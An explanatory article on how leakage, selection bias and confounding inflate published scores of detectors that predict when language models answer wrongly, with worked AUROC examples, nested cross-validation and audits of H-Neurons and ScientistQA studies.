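# Leakage, selection bias and confounding in research that predicts when language models are wrong

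## How error detectors are built and scored, and how the scores go wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text usually reads well even when it is false, and researchers call these fluent falsehoods hallucinations. An error detector is a rule or trained classifier that returns a number for how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. A system with a good detector could withhold doubtful answers, check them against a source or pass them to a person.

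Published scores for these detectors often disagree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 0.790 for comparing repeated answers to the same question and 0.687 for a classifier on the model's internal activations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested both types of detector on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and found the opposite order, with about 0.63 for comparing repeated answers and 0.81 for a classifier on activations. The two studies used different models, datasets and labels, and any of these differences can change a score, as can a mistake in the evaluation.

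### From question to score

Most studies follow roughly the same steps. Li and colleagues, who ran 16 detectors over 17 datasets, proceeded like this:

1. They put questions to a language model and stored its answers. They also stored five further answers per question, drawn with some randomness, together with token probabilities and internal activations.
2. They gave each answer a correctness label, "right" or "wrong". A second language model did the marking by comparing the answer with reference answers. Refusals to answer dropped out of the data.
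3. They turned each answer into features, meaning numbers that might differ between right and wrong answers.
4. For detectors that need training, they fitted a classifier to part of the data. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Other detectors use a single feature as the score and skip this step.
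5. They scored answers that had played no part in the fitting, and compared the scores with the labels.

The features come from four places. The easiest to use is the text of the answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) fits a logistic classifier to six features of an answer's surface form. Such a classifier can use features like the number of words.

Using token probabilities requires more access to the model. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One measure in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the logarithm of the highest probability at each step, averaged over the answer. If the top probabilities for a three-token answer are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is about −0.34; complete certainty would give 0. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam,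 Finzi and Kolter, 2025) uses probabilities less directly. The model is asked some fifty follow-up questions, such as whether it thinks its answer is correct, and the probability of "yes" to each becomes a feature.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The method draws ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers fall in one group and 0.67 if they split six to four. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't catch a misconception the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then low.

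The last source is the hidden state, the vector of activations that a language model computes at a given layer and token. A small classifier trained on hidden states is called a probe. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. For a hidden state h, the probe returns σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

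### AUROC

Nearly all of these studies report AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = Pr(wrong scores higher) + ½ Pr(tie)

Take six answers.

| Answer | Label | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0.7 |
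| C | wrong | 0.6 |
| D | wrong | 0.4 |
| E | right | 0.4 |
| F | right | 0.1 |

Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A ranks above all three right answers, for 3 points. C ranks above E and F but not B, for 2 points. D ranks above F, ties with E and ranks below B, for 1.5 points. The AUROC is 6.5 / 9, or 0.72. A value below 0.5 would mean that the detector tends to rank right answers above wrong ones.

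The measure uses only the order of the scores, so nobody has to pick a threshold, and it does not depend on what share of the answers is wrong. But a reliable estimate needs enough right answers and enough wrong ones. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two small models with 200 trivia questions each. One model got 12 questions right and the other got 5, so each of the second model's right answers appears in a fifth of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For semantic entropy on the first model, the paper reports 0.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.86. It also reports that the ranking of the detectors reversed between the two models, but with intervals that wide, chance could have produced the reversal.

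AUROC also depends on accurate labels. On a second dataset, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the AUROCs of the same four detectors fell from 0.69–0.89 to 0.46–0.59. Mittal and Mittal blame the automatic labeller, which marked about 60 percent of answers as right, although published accuracy for such models is below 30 percent. That is good evidence that the labels were bad, but the detectors may also have failed, because misconceptions are the kind of error that agreement among samples misses. Mittal and Mittal had not yet relabelled the answers to separate the two explanations.

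### Training, validation and test data

A classifier with enough features can fit almost any set of labels, so its score on the answers it was trained on is little evidence of how well it detects errors in new ones. Researchers therefore split the data into three sets. They fit the classifier on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of it (such as which layer to read or how many features to keep), and compute the reported score on the test set. Li and colleagues split each dataset 60/20/20, with the same proportion of wrong answers in each set.

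When data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation makes better use of them. With 500 answers and k = 5, the researcher makes five folds of 100, fits the classifier on four of them, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been scored. Each answer is then scored by a classifier that was not trained on it. This holds only if each round starts from scratch, including preparatory steps such as computing the averages used to rescale the features. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports five-fold cross-validation of this kind. It also reports a useful check, in which detection fell to chance when the labels were shuffled at random. If a detector still does well on shuffled labels, information about the test labels is leaking into it. The check can miss problems caused by answer length, duplicated questions or anything else correlated with the labels, because shuffling breaks those links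 too.

Cross-validation still overstates a detector's performance if the researcher chooses settings based on results from the same folds used to score the detector. Nested cross-validation prevents this. Scores can also be too high if related items land in different folds. A grouped split avoids this by keeping related items in the same fold.

### Leakage, selection bias and confounding

Leakage occurs when a detector is trained, selected or tested with information it would not have in real use, such as the correct answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that four of six popular benchmarks put the correct answer in the text the model reads. On one of them, a program that only compared wording, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98.

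Selection bias arises when researchers choose features, layers or settings because they did well on the same data used to score the detector. Suppose someone tests 32 unrelated features, none of which predicts errors, on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The AUROC of such a feature averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)) for m right and n wrong answers, or 0.058 here. The best of the 32 will score about two standard deviations above the average, near 0.62, but will drop back to 0.5 on new answers.

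A confounder is a property, such as difficulty, that is associated with the label and lets a detector score well without detecting the errors themselves. Suppose a model is usually right about capital cities and usually wrong about medieval bishops, and its token probabilities are lower for questions about bishops. A detector that uses those probabilities will score well on a mixture of the two topics, even if it cannot tell a right answer about a bishop from a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues construct a case in which a detector has an AUROC of 0.9 over all answers together (pooled AUROC) but 0.5 among answers to the same question (within-question AUROC).

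Leakage and selection bias make the score overstate how well the detector would do on new answers, so a clean repeat of the study would give a lower score. With confounding, a repeat on new questions from the same mixture would give about the same score, but the researcher misinterprets it by treating a measure of difficulty as a measure of error. A detector that measures difficulty may be good enough for deciding which questions to send to a human expert, but it doesn't help with picking the best of ten answers to one question.

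Whether a feature such as answer length counts as leakage depends on why it is associated with wrong answers. If wrong answers in a dataset are longer because its creators had them written that way, length is leakage. If the model in use writes longer answers when it is wrong, length is a fair clue and the detector's score is valid, but length is still a confounder for any claim to have found a sign of truthfulness inside the model.

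### Leakage in other sciences

These problems also occur in other research that uses machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathers reviews from fields that have adopted machine learning and sorts the errors into eight types. The paper uses "leakage" broadly, to include feature selection on test data, and uses "selection bias" to mean an unrepresentative test set. The right-hand column below adds hypothetical counterparts from error detection.

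| Type | How it arises | Counterpart in error detection |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on the data they fitted it to | Reporting a probe's score on its training answers |
| Joint pre-processing | Preparatory steps use training and test data together | Rescaling hidden states by averages that include test answers |
| Joint feature selection | Test data help decide which features stay | Keeping the neurons that best separate all answers |
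| Duplicates | The same item is in both sets | One trivia question that occurs twice |
| Illegitimate features | A feature stands in for the outcome | A reference answer in the prompt |
| Temporal leakage | In a forecasting task, test data predate training data | Fitting on this year's questions, testing on last year's |
| Non-independence | Training and test items share a person or unit | Answers to one question on both sides |
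| Sampling bias | Test items do not represent the cases that the claim covers | Dropping answers that were hard to label |

Some real cases of leakage are obvious. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Another claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but its training and test data contained images of the same patients.

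The 2023 paper counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields. An earlier version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329. The running list on Princeton University's page of the same name had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The count depends on judgement. For example, the 2022 version includes 62 radiology papers from one review, while the later list includes only 16 from it. Kapoor and Narayanan call their figure a lower bound because most reviewers read papers without checking the code. The figure also cannot serve as an error rate, because the reviews are not a random sample of science.

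Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars to see how leakage affects conclusions. They found 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four contained leakage, and they were the only four to claim that complex methods, such as random forests, clearly outperformed logistic regression. One paper filled in missing values using training and test data together, two misused a dataset whose missing values had been filled in that way, and the fourth included proxies for the outcome among its predictors. None of these errors could have been found by reading the papers alone. After correction, the advantage of complex methods disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC in the other.

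Leakage affected the simple models too, but the complex ones had more capacity to exploit it. This is a concern for work on hidden states, where features can far outnumber examples. One probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested uses 49,164 features per answer, and most of their datasets have about 500 answers.

### When the detector is a safeguard

An inflated score does more harm once people rely on the detector. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows. Whoever installs such a gate must decide how many false alarms to tolerate and then accept the errors it misses.

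In tests by Obeso and colleagues on long answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 72 percent of invented details at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 and caught 39 percent at the same rate. If 200 of 1,000 details were invented, both detectors would raise 80 false alarms, but the probe would miss about 55 inventions and semantic entropy about 122. A clinic that bought a detector with a reported AUROC of 0.90 and in fact got 0.71 would let through more than twice as many inventions as it had planned for, and would not find out in daily use unless someone checked the answers that passed. Obeso and colleagues consider even their probes too unreliable for production, because cutting hallucinations meaningfully meant giving up about half of the correct answers.

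Confounding can make an error detector respond to the difficulty of a question instead of whether the answer is wrong. A safeguard that uses such a detector withholds answers to obscure questions, many of them correct, and lets through mistakes on questions that look easy.

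## Choosing features and layers on the test data: the search for hallucination neurons

Selection bias can produce a high score from data that contain no signal. This can happen when there are many candidate features and few labelled answers, and the researcher searches the whole dataset for features that correlate with wrong answers before dividing it into folds for cross-validation. The labels in each test fold then affect which features the classifier uses. This leak is easy to miss because the classifier never trains on the fold it is scored on.

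### How noise becomes accuracy

If a researcher has 100 answers, half of them wrong, and 5,000 features that are random numbers, the true correlation of each feature with the label is 0. In a sample of 100, the measured correlations scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so about 20 of the 5,000 features will fall beyond ±0.29 by chance. If the researcher keeps the 20 features with the strongest correlations, those correlations will average about 0.31 in absolute value.

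A correlation r of that size means that right and wrong answers differ on the feature by 2r/√(1 − r²), or about 0.65 standard deviations. If a classifier adds up all 20 features with the right signs, the difference between the groups grows 20-fold while the noise grows only by a factor of √20, so the groups end up 0.65 × √20 ≈ 2.9 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves at that distance, the AUROC is Φ(2.9/√2) ≈ 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A real classifier has to estimate its weights from the 80 answers in each training part, which lowers the AUROC, but the cross-validated value stays above 0.9 even though the true value is 0.5.

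The held-out answers show the same chance correlations because they were among the 100 used to select the features. If the researcher instead selects 20 features in each round using only the 80 training answers, the chance correlations don't carry over to the 20 held-out answers, and the AUROC drops to about 0.5.

Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan described the bias from choosing features on the test data in 2002, in work on gene expression, where a study may measure thousands of genes in fewer than a hundred patients. Su, Hong and colleagues (2008), in *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, call it the most severe bias of its kind and credit Ambroise's paper and one by Simon and colleagues. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, from 2006, calls the bias well known but cites nine publications whose results are affected by it. Su and colleagues avoided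 it by choosing 50 genes from the training patients alone, and on one lymphoma dataset with 58 patients and 6,817 genes their classifier predicted who would be cured with an accuracy of only 49 percent.

Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, put numbers on the damage in radiomics, the field that predicts diagnoses and outcomes from features of medical scans. The study ran ten public datasets through the same methods twice, once with feature selection before cross-validation and once with selection inside each fold. The wrong order gave the higher AUROC on all ten, by 0.02 to 0.149 and by 0.094 on average. Five of them show the range:

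| Dataset | Patients | Features | AUROC, selection before | AUROC, selection inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toivonen2019, prostate cancer | 100 | 7,105 | 1.000 | 0.854 |
| Hosny2018C, lung cancer | 183 | 1,004 | 0.770 | 0.621 |
| Keek2020, head and neck cancer | 273 | 1,322 | 0.765 | 0.678 |
| Carvalho2018, lung cancer | 262 | 117 | 0.687 | 0.646 |
| Song2020, prostate cancer | 260 | 264 | 0.985 | 0.965 |

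Inflation tended to be worse where there were fewer patients per feature (a correlation of −0.72 across the ten datasets). On Carvalho2018, the only dataset with more patients than features, the inflation could have been due to chance. The scores in the right-hand column are still somewhat biased, because Demircioğlu took the best of many combinations of method and classifier under both orders. This milder bias affects both columns, so the comparison isolates the effect of feature selection.

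Work on hidden states also uses data with far more features than examples. The large probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested has roughly 100 times as many features as answers, a higher ratio than that of features to patients in Toivonen2019.

### Picking the best layer

Choosing a layer on the test data is a smaller version of the same mistake. The researcher trains one probe per layer, scores them all on the test set and reports the best. Su and colleagues describe the equivalent in genetics, where researchers use the training samples to generate candidate gene sets but the validation samples to choose among them, and they consider this less severe.

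Picking the best of 32 unrelated, useless features scored on 100 answers gained about 0.12 in AUROC. Layers are closely related, because each one passes on most of its input to the next. If the errors in any two layers' AUROCs correlate at ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which leaves about 0.04 at ρ = 0.9. With 800 answers instead of 100, the standard error of each AUROC falls from about 0.06 to 0.02, and the gain falls from 0.04 to a little over 0.01.

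The gain grows further when researchers also try several token positions, penalties and types of classifier and report the best result. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, a 2009 study on gene-expression data, compared ten classification methods to distinguish the optimism caused by tuning a method from that caused by choosing among methods. It described the effect of choosing among methods as drastic.

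### H-Neurons

A search for individual neurons associated with false answers has far more candidates than a search over layers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating. A neuron here is one unit in the feedforward part of a layer. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model and one of the six they studied, has 348,160 neurons.

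To find the neurons, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times. GPT-4o marked the words that carried the factual claim. They computed each neuron's share of its layer's output by dividing the length of the vector that the neuron contributes by the length of the whole output vector. They averaged this share separately over the marked words and over the remaining words.

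A logistic regression was trained on these shares to distinguish the marked words of wrong answers from everything else. Its training loss included an L1 penalty, λ·Σ|θ|, where the θ are the weights. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". In Gemma-3-4B they make up 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 neurons.

Gao and colleagues tested the classifier on single sampled answers, half of them correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. On TriviaQA, the H-Neuron classifier was right about 70 to 84 percent of answers, depending on the model, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. Without further training, it scored 63 to 72 percent on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and 66 to 76 percent on the biomedical questions of BioASQ.

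With 348,160 features and 2,000 training answers, selecting neurons on the test data could have produced almost any score. The transfer results are evidence against this kind of selection effect, because Gao and colleagues chose the neurons without using answers from NQ-Open or BioASQ. The TriviaQA score is a little less secure, because they set the strength of the penalty by a search that rewarded accuracy on held-out answers plus the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. If those held-out answers were also the test answers, this choice inflated the score somewhat.

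The fourth test used questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. H-Neurons scored between 72 and 97 percent in five models, but only 43 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing and worse than the 51 percent for random neurons in the same model. That contradicts the paper's statement that H-Neurons beat random ones in every model and setting. In Mistral-7B, random neurons reached 81 percent, so the signal on these questions can be found almost anywhere in that model's network.

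Random neurons are also a weak baseline. Outperforming them shows that the selection found informative neurons, but thousands of others could carry the same information.

### The re-examination

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues took up that question in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, using 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They fixed the penalty in advance and trained a separate probe on each dataset. The probes kept two to ten neurons and still detected wrong answers. On Gemma, their AUROCs were 0.811 for TriviaQA, 0.974 for BioASQ and 0.628 for NQ-Open.

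Cavus and colleagues write that their "gaps" exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two papers define the gap differently. The original gap is the accuracy of the H-Neurons minus the accuracy of random neurons, while the new one is AUROC minus 0.5. Cavus and colleagues also describe the original gaps as coming from a different model family, but the figures they quote match the original results for Gemma-3-4B, the same model they used. A fairer comparison uses the new probe trained on TriviaQA, as the original was, and measures balanced accuracy. This is the average of a probe's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, and it equals plain accuracy when half the answers are wrong.

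| Gemma 3 4B, tested on | Original gap (accuracy) | New gap (AUROC) | Original accuracy | New balanced accuracy, TriviaQA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.149 | 0.311 | 0.769 | 0.712 |
| BioASQ | 0.150 | 0.474 | 0.710 | 0.781 |
| NQ-Open | 0.110 | 0.128 | 0.707 | 0.653 |

On this scale, the re-examination scores lower than the original on two datasets and higher on one, which makes it a fair replication of the detection result but not an improvement on it. The studies also label refusals differently. Gao and colleagues left them out of the wrong answers they trained on, whereas Cavus and colleagues counted them as incorrect, so the Cavus probes may work partly by detecting refusals.

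Whether the selected neurons are special is a separate matter, and here the results are much less favourable. An L1 penalty has a known weakness with correlated features. If two neurons rise and fall together, either will do, and the penalty tends to keep just one. Small changes in the data can then decide which. Cavus and colleagues looked for signs of this in three ways on Gemma:

- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in size with some neuron outside the selected set.
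- They redrew the training data five times with replacement and selected again each time. The overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) averaged 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. Two sets of ten that share seven neurons would score 0.54.
- They replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated features. At most a quarter of the original selection was among the top-ranked neurons under the new penalty, and on NQ-Open none was.

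No neuron was selected for all three datasets, although TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four. Yet the TriviaQA probe scored 0.721 on NQ-Open, higher than both reported runs of the NQ-Open probe (0.628 and 0.702). Most likely, many neurons carry the information and each search finds a different handful. The correlations alone would not prove this, because two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance. A more direct test would be to remove the selected neurons, repeat the search on the rest and see whether the score falls.

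Both teams also changed the neurons' activity. Gao and colleagues multiplied it by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more compliant, in that they accepted more false premises, gave up more correct answers under pressure and followed more harmful instructions. Cavus and colleagues switched the selected neurons off in Gemma, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Switching off random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2 percent, so the effect specific to H-Neurons is about one percentage point. Cavus and colleagues call this an effect beyond random neurons, but their significance test compares the 47.2 percent only with the untouched model. It is also odd that accuracy fell, since these neurons are supposed to cause hallucinations. One possible reason is that the model declined more questions, which their marking counts as errors.

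A handful of neurons can detect wrong answers to some degree, but there is little reason to call them *the* hallucination neurons. Neither paper establishes what they respond to. The right and wrong training answers came from different questions, so a neuron that reacts to unfamiliar topics would also have been selected.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation prevents both mistakes, because it makes every choice inside the training data. With 500 answers it goes like this:

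1. Divide the answers into five outer folds of 100, keeping answers to the same question together.
2. Put the first outer fold aside and divide the other 400 answers into five inner folds of 80.
3. For every combination of settings, say 32 layers times five penalty strengths, train on four inner folds and score the fifth, in rotation. Redo the rescaling and the feature selection each time.
4. Take the combination with the best average inner score and train it again on all 400 answers.
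5. Score the outer fold with it, once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds and average the five scores.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) kept the test data out of the choice of layer. Its probe reads the hidden state at the end of a programming task and predicts whether the code that a small Qwen model is about to write will pass its tests. In each of 50 random splits of 444 tasks, Di Cicco set aside a fifth as a test set, used cross-validation on the rest to choose among eight layers and five penalty strengths, and then scored the chosen probe once on the test set. The mean AUROC was 0.881. Cross-validation chose layer 30 in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13, but it chose every layer at least twice. The choice made little difference, since the average validation scores of the eight layers all lay between 0.873 and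 0.878.

Nested cross-validation evaluates a procedure rather than a single detector, because each outer fold may select different settings. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, notes that there is no agreed way to choose a final model afterwards. A common solution is to run ordinary cross-validation once more on all the data and train a model with the best settings. Demircioğlu also says that nested cross-validation is rare in radiomics because it takes so much computation. That reason is weak for linear probes, since Di Cicco's design needs only about 10,000 small regressions. Nested cross-validation does not prevent leakage from duplicates in different outer folds.

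### How much optimism there is in practice

Choosing the best layer on the test data adds little measured optimism. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to read spelling properties, such as a word's last letter, from 12 layers in each of 16 models. The best layer's accuracy exceeded that of a layer chosen on other folds by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. These accuracies come from spelling tasks with 800 examples each and are only a rough guide to AUROCs in error detection. An older comparison by Wainer and Cawley, cited in Demircioğlu's 2026 paper, found no practical difference between ordinary and nested cross-validation, but only on data with more samples than features.

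Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report a bias of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large, and conclude that their choice of settings did not inflate their scores. Their probes first compress the hidden state to a few directions. The nested version chose how many to use, while the ordinary version always used eight, so the comparison tests whether tuning beats a fixed choice of eight. To measure optimism, they would need to compare the nested score with the best score from trying every number. The bias is negative for GPT-2-Large because eight is a poor choice for that model, which scored 0.761 with eight directions and 0.786 with five. Qwen2-7B also did better with five, scoring 0.916. Subtracting the nested scores (0.788 for GPT-2-Large and 0.905 for Qwen2-7B) from the five-direction scores gives an optimism of −0.002 and 0.011 respectively, which is still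 small.

A fixed setting, such as eight directions or a particular layer, may also have been chosen after someone saw results on the same questions. Cho and colleagues state in their main text that the inner loop selected both the layer and the number of directions, but their appendix lists only numbers of directions. Their headline AUROCs, which use the best layer for each model, are 0.94 for Qwen2-7B and 0.84 for GPT-2-Large. These are 0.035 and 0.05 above the nested scores. Part of each gap may come from choosing the layer and part from differences between the probes, but the nested comparison cannot separate the two.

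All these figures apply to choices among a few dozen similar options, with hundreds of examples. They don't justify wider searches on test data, or using test data to choose settings, as one study of the RAGTruth dataset did.

### What shuffled labels can show

What a test with shuffled labels reveals about leakage depends on when the shuffling happens. In the example with 5,000 noise features:

| When the researcher shuffles | AUROC | What a score near 0.5 rules out |
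|---|---|---|
| After training, test labels only | about 0.5 | No form of leakage |
| After choosing the 20 features, before cross-validation | about 0.5 | Training on the test answers |
| Before everything, then a full rerun | above 0.9 | Feature selection on the test answers as well |

A shuffled-label test can detect bias from feature selection only if the whole procedure, including the search for features, is rerun on the shuffled labels. If the labels are shuffled after the detector has scored the answers, its AUROC will be about 0.5 even if test data leaked earlier. If they are shuffled after the features are chosen, the test also misses the bias, because features that matched the old labels by chance are ordinary noise under the new ones. A full rerun repeats the search and finds 20 new features that match the shuffled labels by chance. It should be repeated many times, because a single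 shuffle of 100 answers can easily give 0.44 or 0.56. The average is the score the procedure gets when there is no real signal. If the best of 32 layers averages 0.54 on shuffled labels, a real score should be compared with 0.54, not 0.5.

None of the three exposes a confounder such as answer length, because shuffling breaks its link with the label too.

*The Detectability Gap* reports a leakage audit that goes beyond shuffling. Its detector tries to flag errors in diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over many steps, before the answer is finished. At each of 31 checkpoints, the audit replaced all later steps with noise and recomputed the features. The features did not change, so the detector uses no information from later steps. Corrupting the stored reference answers did not change the features either, which is strong evidence against the correct answers leaking to the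 detector. A search for duplicates found no problem.

The shuffling test is harder to interpret. Detection fell to chance, but the audit does not specify when the labels were shuffled, so the result could belong in any row of the table. Replacing the features with random numbers, a further check, gave AUROCs within 0.06 of 0.5. A deviation of 0.06 is unremarkable for 200 prompts, the size of the smallest datasets in the paper's main analysis, but for 1,000 it would be more than three standard errors and would need an explanation. Selection is a minor worry here anyway, because the detector has only 36 features.

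Ten of those 36 are priors based on the question. A detector would pass every check in the audit if it used these ten to recognise hard questions and learned nothing about the answers.

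## Related items in both training and test data: ScientistQA and other datasets

Nested cross-validation does not help if the test answers are closely related to the training answers. Error-detection data often contain related answers, because researchers sample several answers to each question or write several questions about each person or document. A random split then puts some of the related answers in the training set and others in the test set.

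With ten answers per question and a random quarter of all answers in the test set, the probability that a question has answers in both the training and test sets is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.94. The test answers are new, but the detector was trained on labeled answers to nearly every question.

How much this helps depends on how strongly the labels cluster by question. Suppose a model gets half of the questions wrong 80 percent of the time and the other half wrong 20 percent of the time. A detector that has memorised which half each question belongs to gives every answer to a hard question the same high score and every answer to an easy one the same low score. A random wrong answer comes from a hard question with probability 0.8, and a random right answer comes from an easy one with probability 0.8. If we pair the two at random, the wrong answer scores higher in 64 percent of pairs and ties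 in 32 percent. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.80. If the error rates were 60 and 40 percent, the AUROC would be 0.60. On questions that weren't in its training data, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Hidden states make this kind of recall easy, because the activations for an answer also depend on the question. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points out that answer formats and signs of difficulty can also carry over between differently worded answers. Grouping the train-test split by question prevents this recall.

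### Several answers to one question

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) measured the effect by changing the split while keeping the answers, labels, features and training procedure fixed. The paper tested its own detector, LOTUS, which condenses hidden states from nine layers into 896 numbers and passes them to a random forest. It also tested HARP, an earlier detector that runs a small neural network on final-layer hidden states. The table gives the increase in AUROC when answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test data.

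| Dataset | Questions | HARP, Qwen2.5-7B | LOTUS, Qwen2.5-7B | HARP, Llama-3.1-8B | LOTUS, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | +0.038 | +0.024 | +0.055 | +0.048 |
| NQ-Open | 3,610 | +0.133 | +0.119 | +0.060 | +0.066 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +0.076 | +0.062 | +0.053 | +0.052 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 440 | +0.119 | +0.069 | +0.107 | +0.076 |

The largest increase was HARP's, from 0.677 to 0.810. Increases tend to be smaller on TriviaQA, probably because a detector trained on thousands of questions learns patterns that also work on new ones, so recognising old ones helps it less. For Qwen on NQ-Open, the training set had few questions, because it could include only those that Qwen got right at least once, so this case is only an apparent exception.

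The two splits produce training and test sets of almost the same size, so readers have to check a paper's code, not just its counts, to tell which split it used. Sharma and colleagues found that the released code for HARP splits by answer and the code for ACT-ViT, another detector, splits in a similar way. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a similar leak inflated results in a 2026 paper by Kirin on a looped language model, which runs the same layers several times.

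### The ScientistQA audit

Splitting the data by question is not enough to prevent leakage if many questions concern the same people. In ScientistQA, each question describes a scientist through facts such as awards and education, and the model must choose between two names. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) proposed a detector for wrong choices of this kind in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They also checked how the split affects the detector's score in an appendix.

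The perturbation method neutralises two words of the question at a time and measures how much each change shifts the model's preference for the name it chose. It then deletes the most influential words and repeats the measurements. Deleting these words should shift the preference towards the right name if one phrase caused a wrong answer, but only weaken the preference if the answer was already right. A logistic regression with a strong penalty combines 127 features, 47 describing the model's scores for the two names and 80 from compressed hidden states.

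The comparison detector is a small neural network that follows a method by Aizierjiang Aiersilan. Its input is the hidden state at the end of the answer, which for Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers.

Tong and colleagues scored both detectors twice, once with all questions about a person in the same fold and once with the questions split at random. Their main test uses the questions for which the model had given the relevant facts correctly when asked for them separately. Llama had 1,077 of these in 335 person groups, about three per group. Splitting at random raised the neural network's AUROC from 0.730 to 0.904, but the perturbation method's only from 0.908 to 0.917. On the full dataset, the neural network rose from 0.646 to 0.810 and the perturbation method from 0.794 to 0.819.

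The neural network's figures come from the paper's text, and its table has somewhat different ones:

| Model and questions | Perturbation, by person | Perturbation, random | Neural network, by person | Neural network, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama, all | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
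| Mistral, all | 0.739 | 0.789 | 0.585 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, known facts | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen, all | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.783 |

For Llama on known facts, the neural network's increase is 0.174 in the text but 0.139 in the table. The 0.730 may come from a different probe in the paper, which scores 0.729 on Aiersilan's hidden states with people grouped. If so, 0.765 is the fairer starting point. The perturbation method's increase is 0.6 points in the text, but the table implies 0.9. These discrepancies don't change the Llama result, since every version shows a large increase for the neural network and a small one for the perturbation method. The figures for Mistral and Qwen deserve more caution because, according to the text, the audit was not completed for those models, although the table includes both.

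The split changes which detector looks better. With random splits the two are nearly level, and in the table the neural network leads on Mistral's known facts and on the full dataset with Qwen. When the split groups items by person, the perturbation method leads by 0.14 or more in every comparison. This result favours the method the audit's authors proposed, but grouping by person is the right test for a detector that will be used on people absent from its training data.

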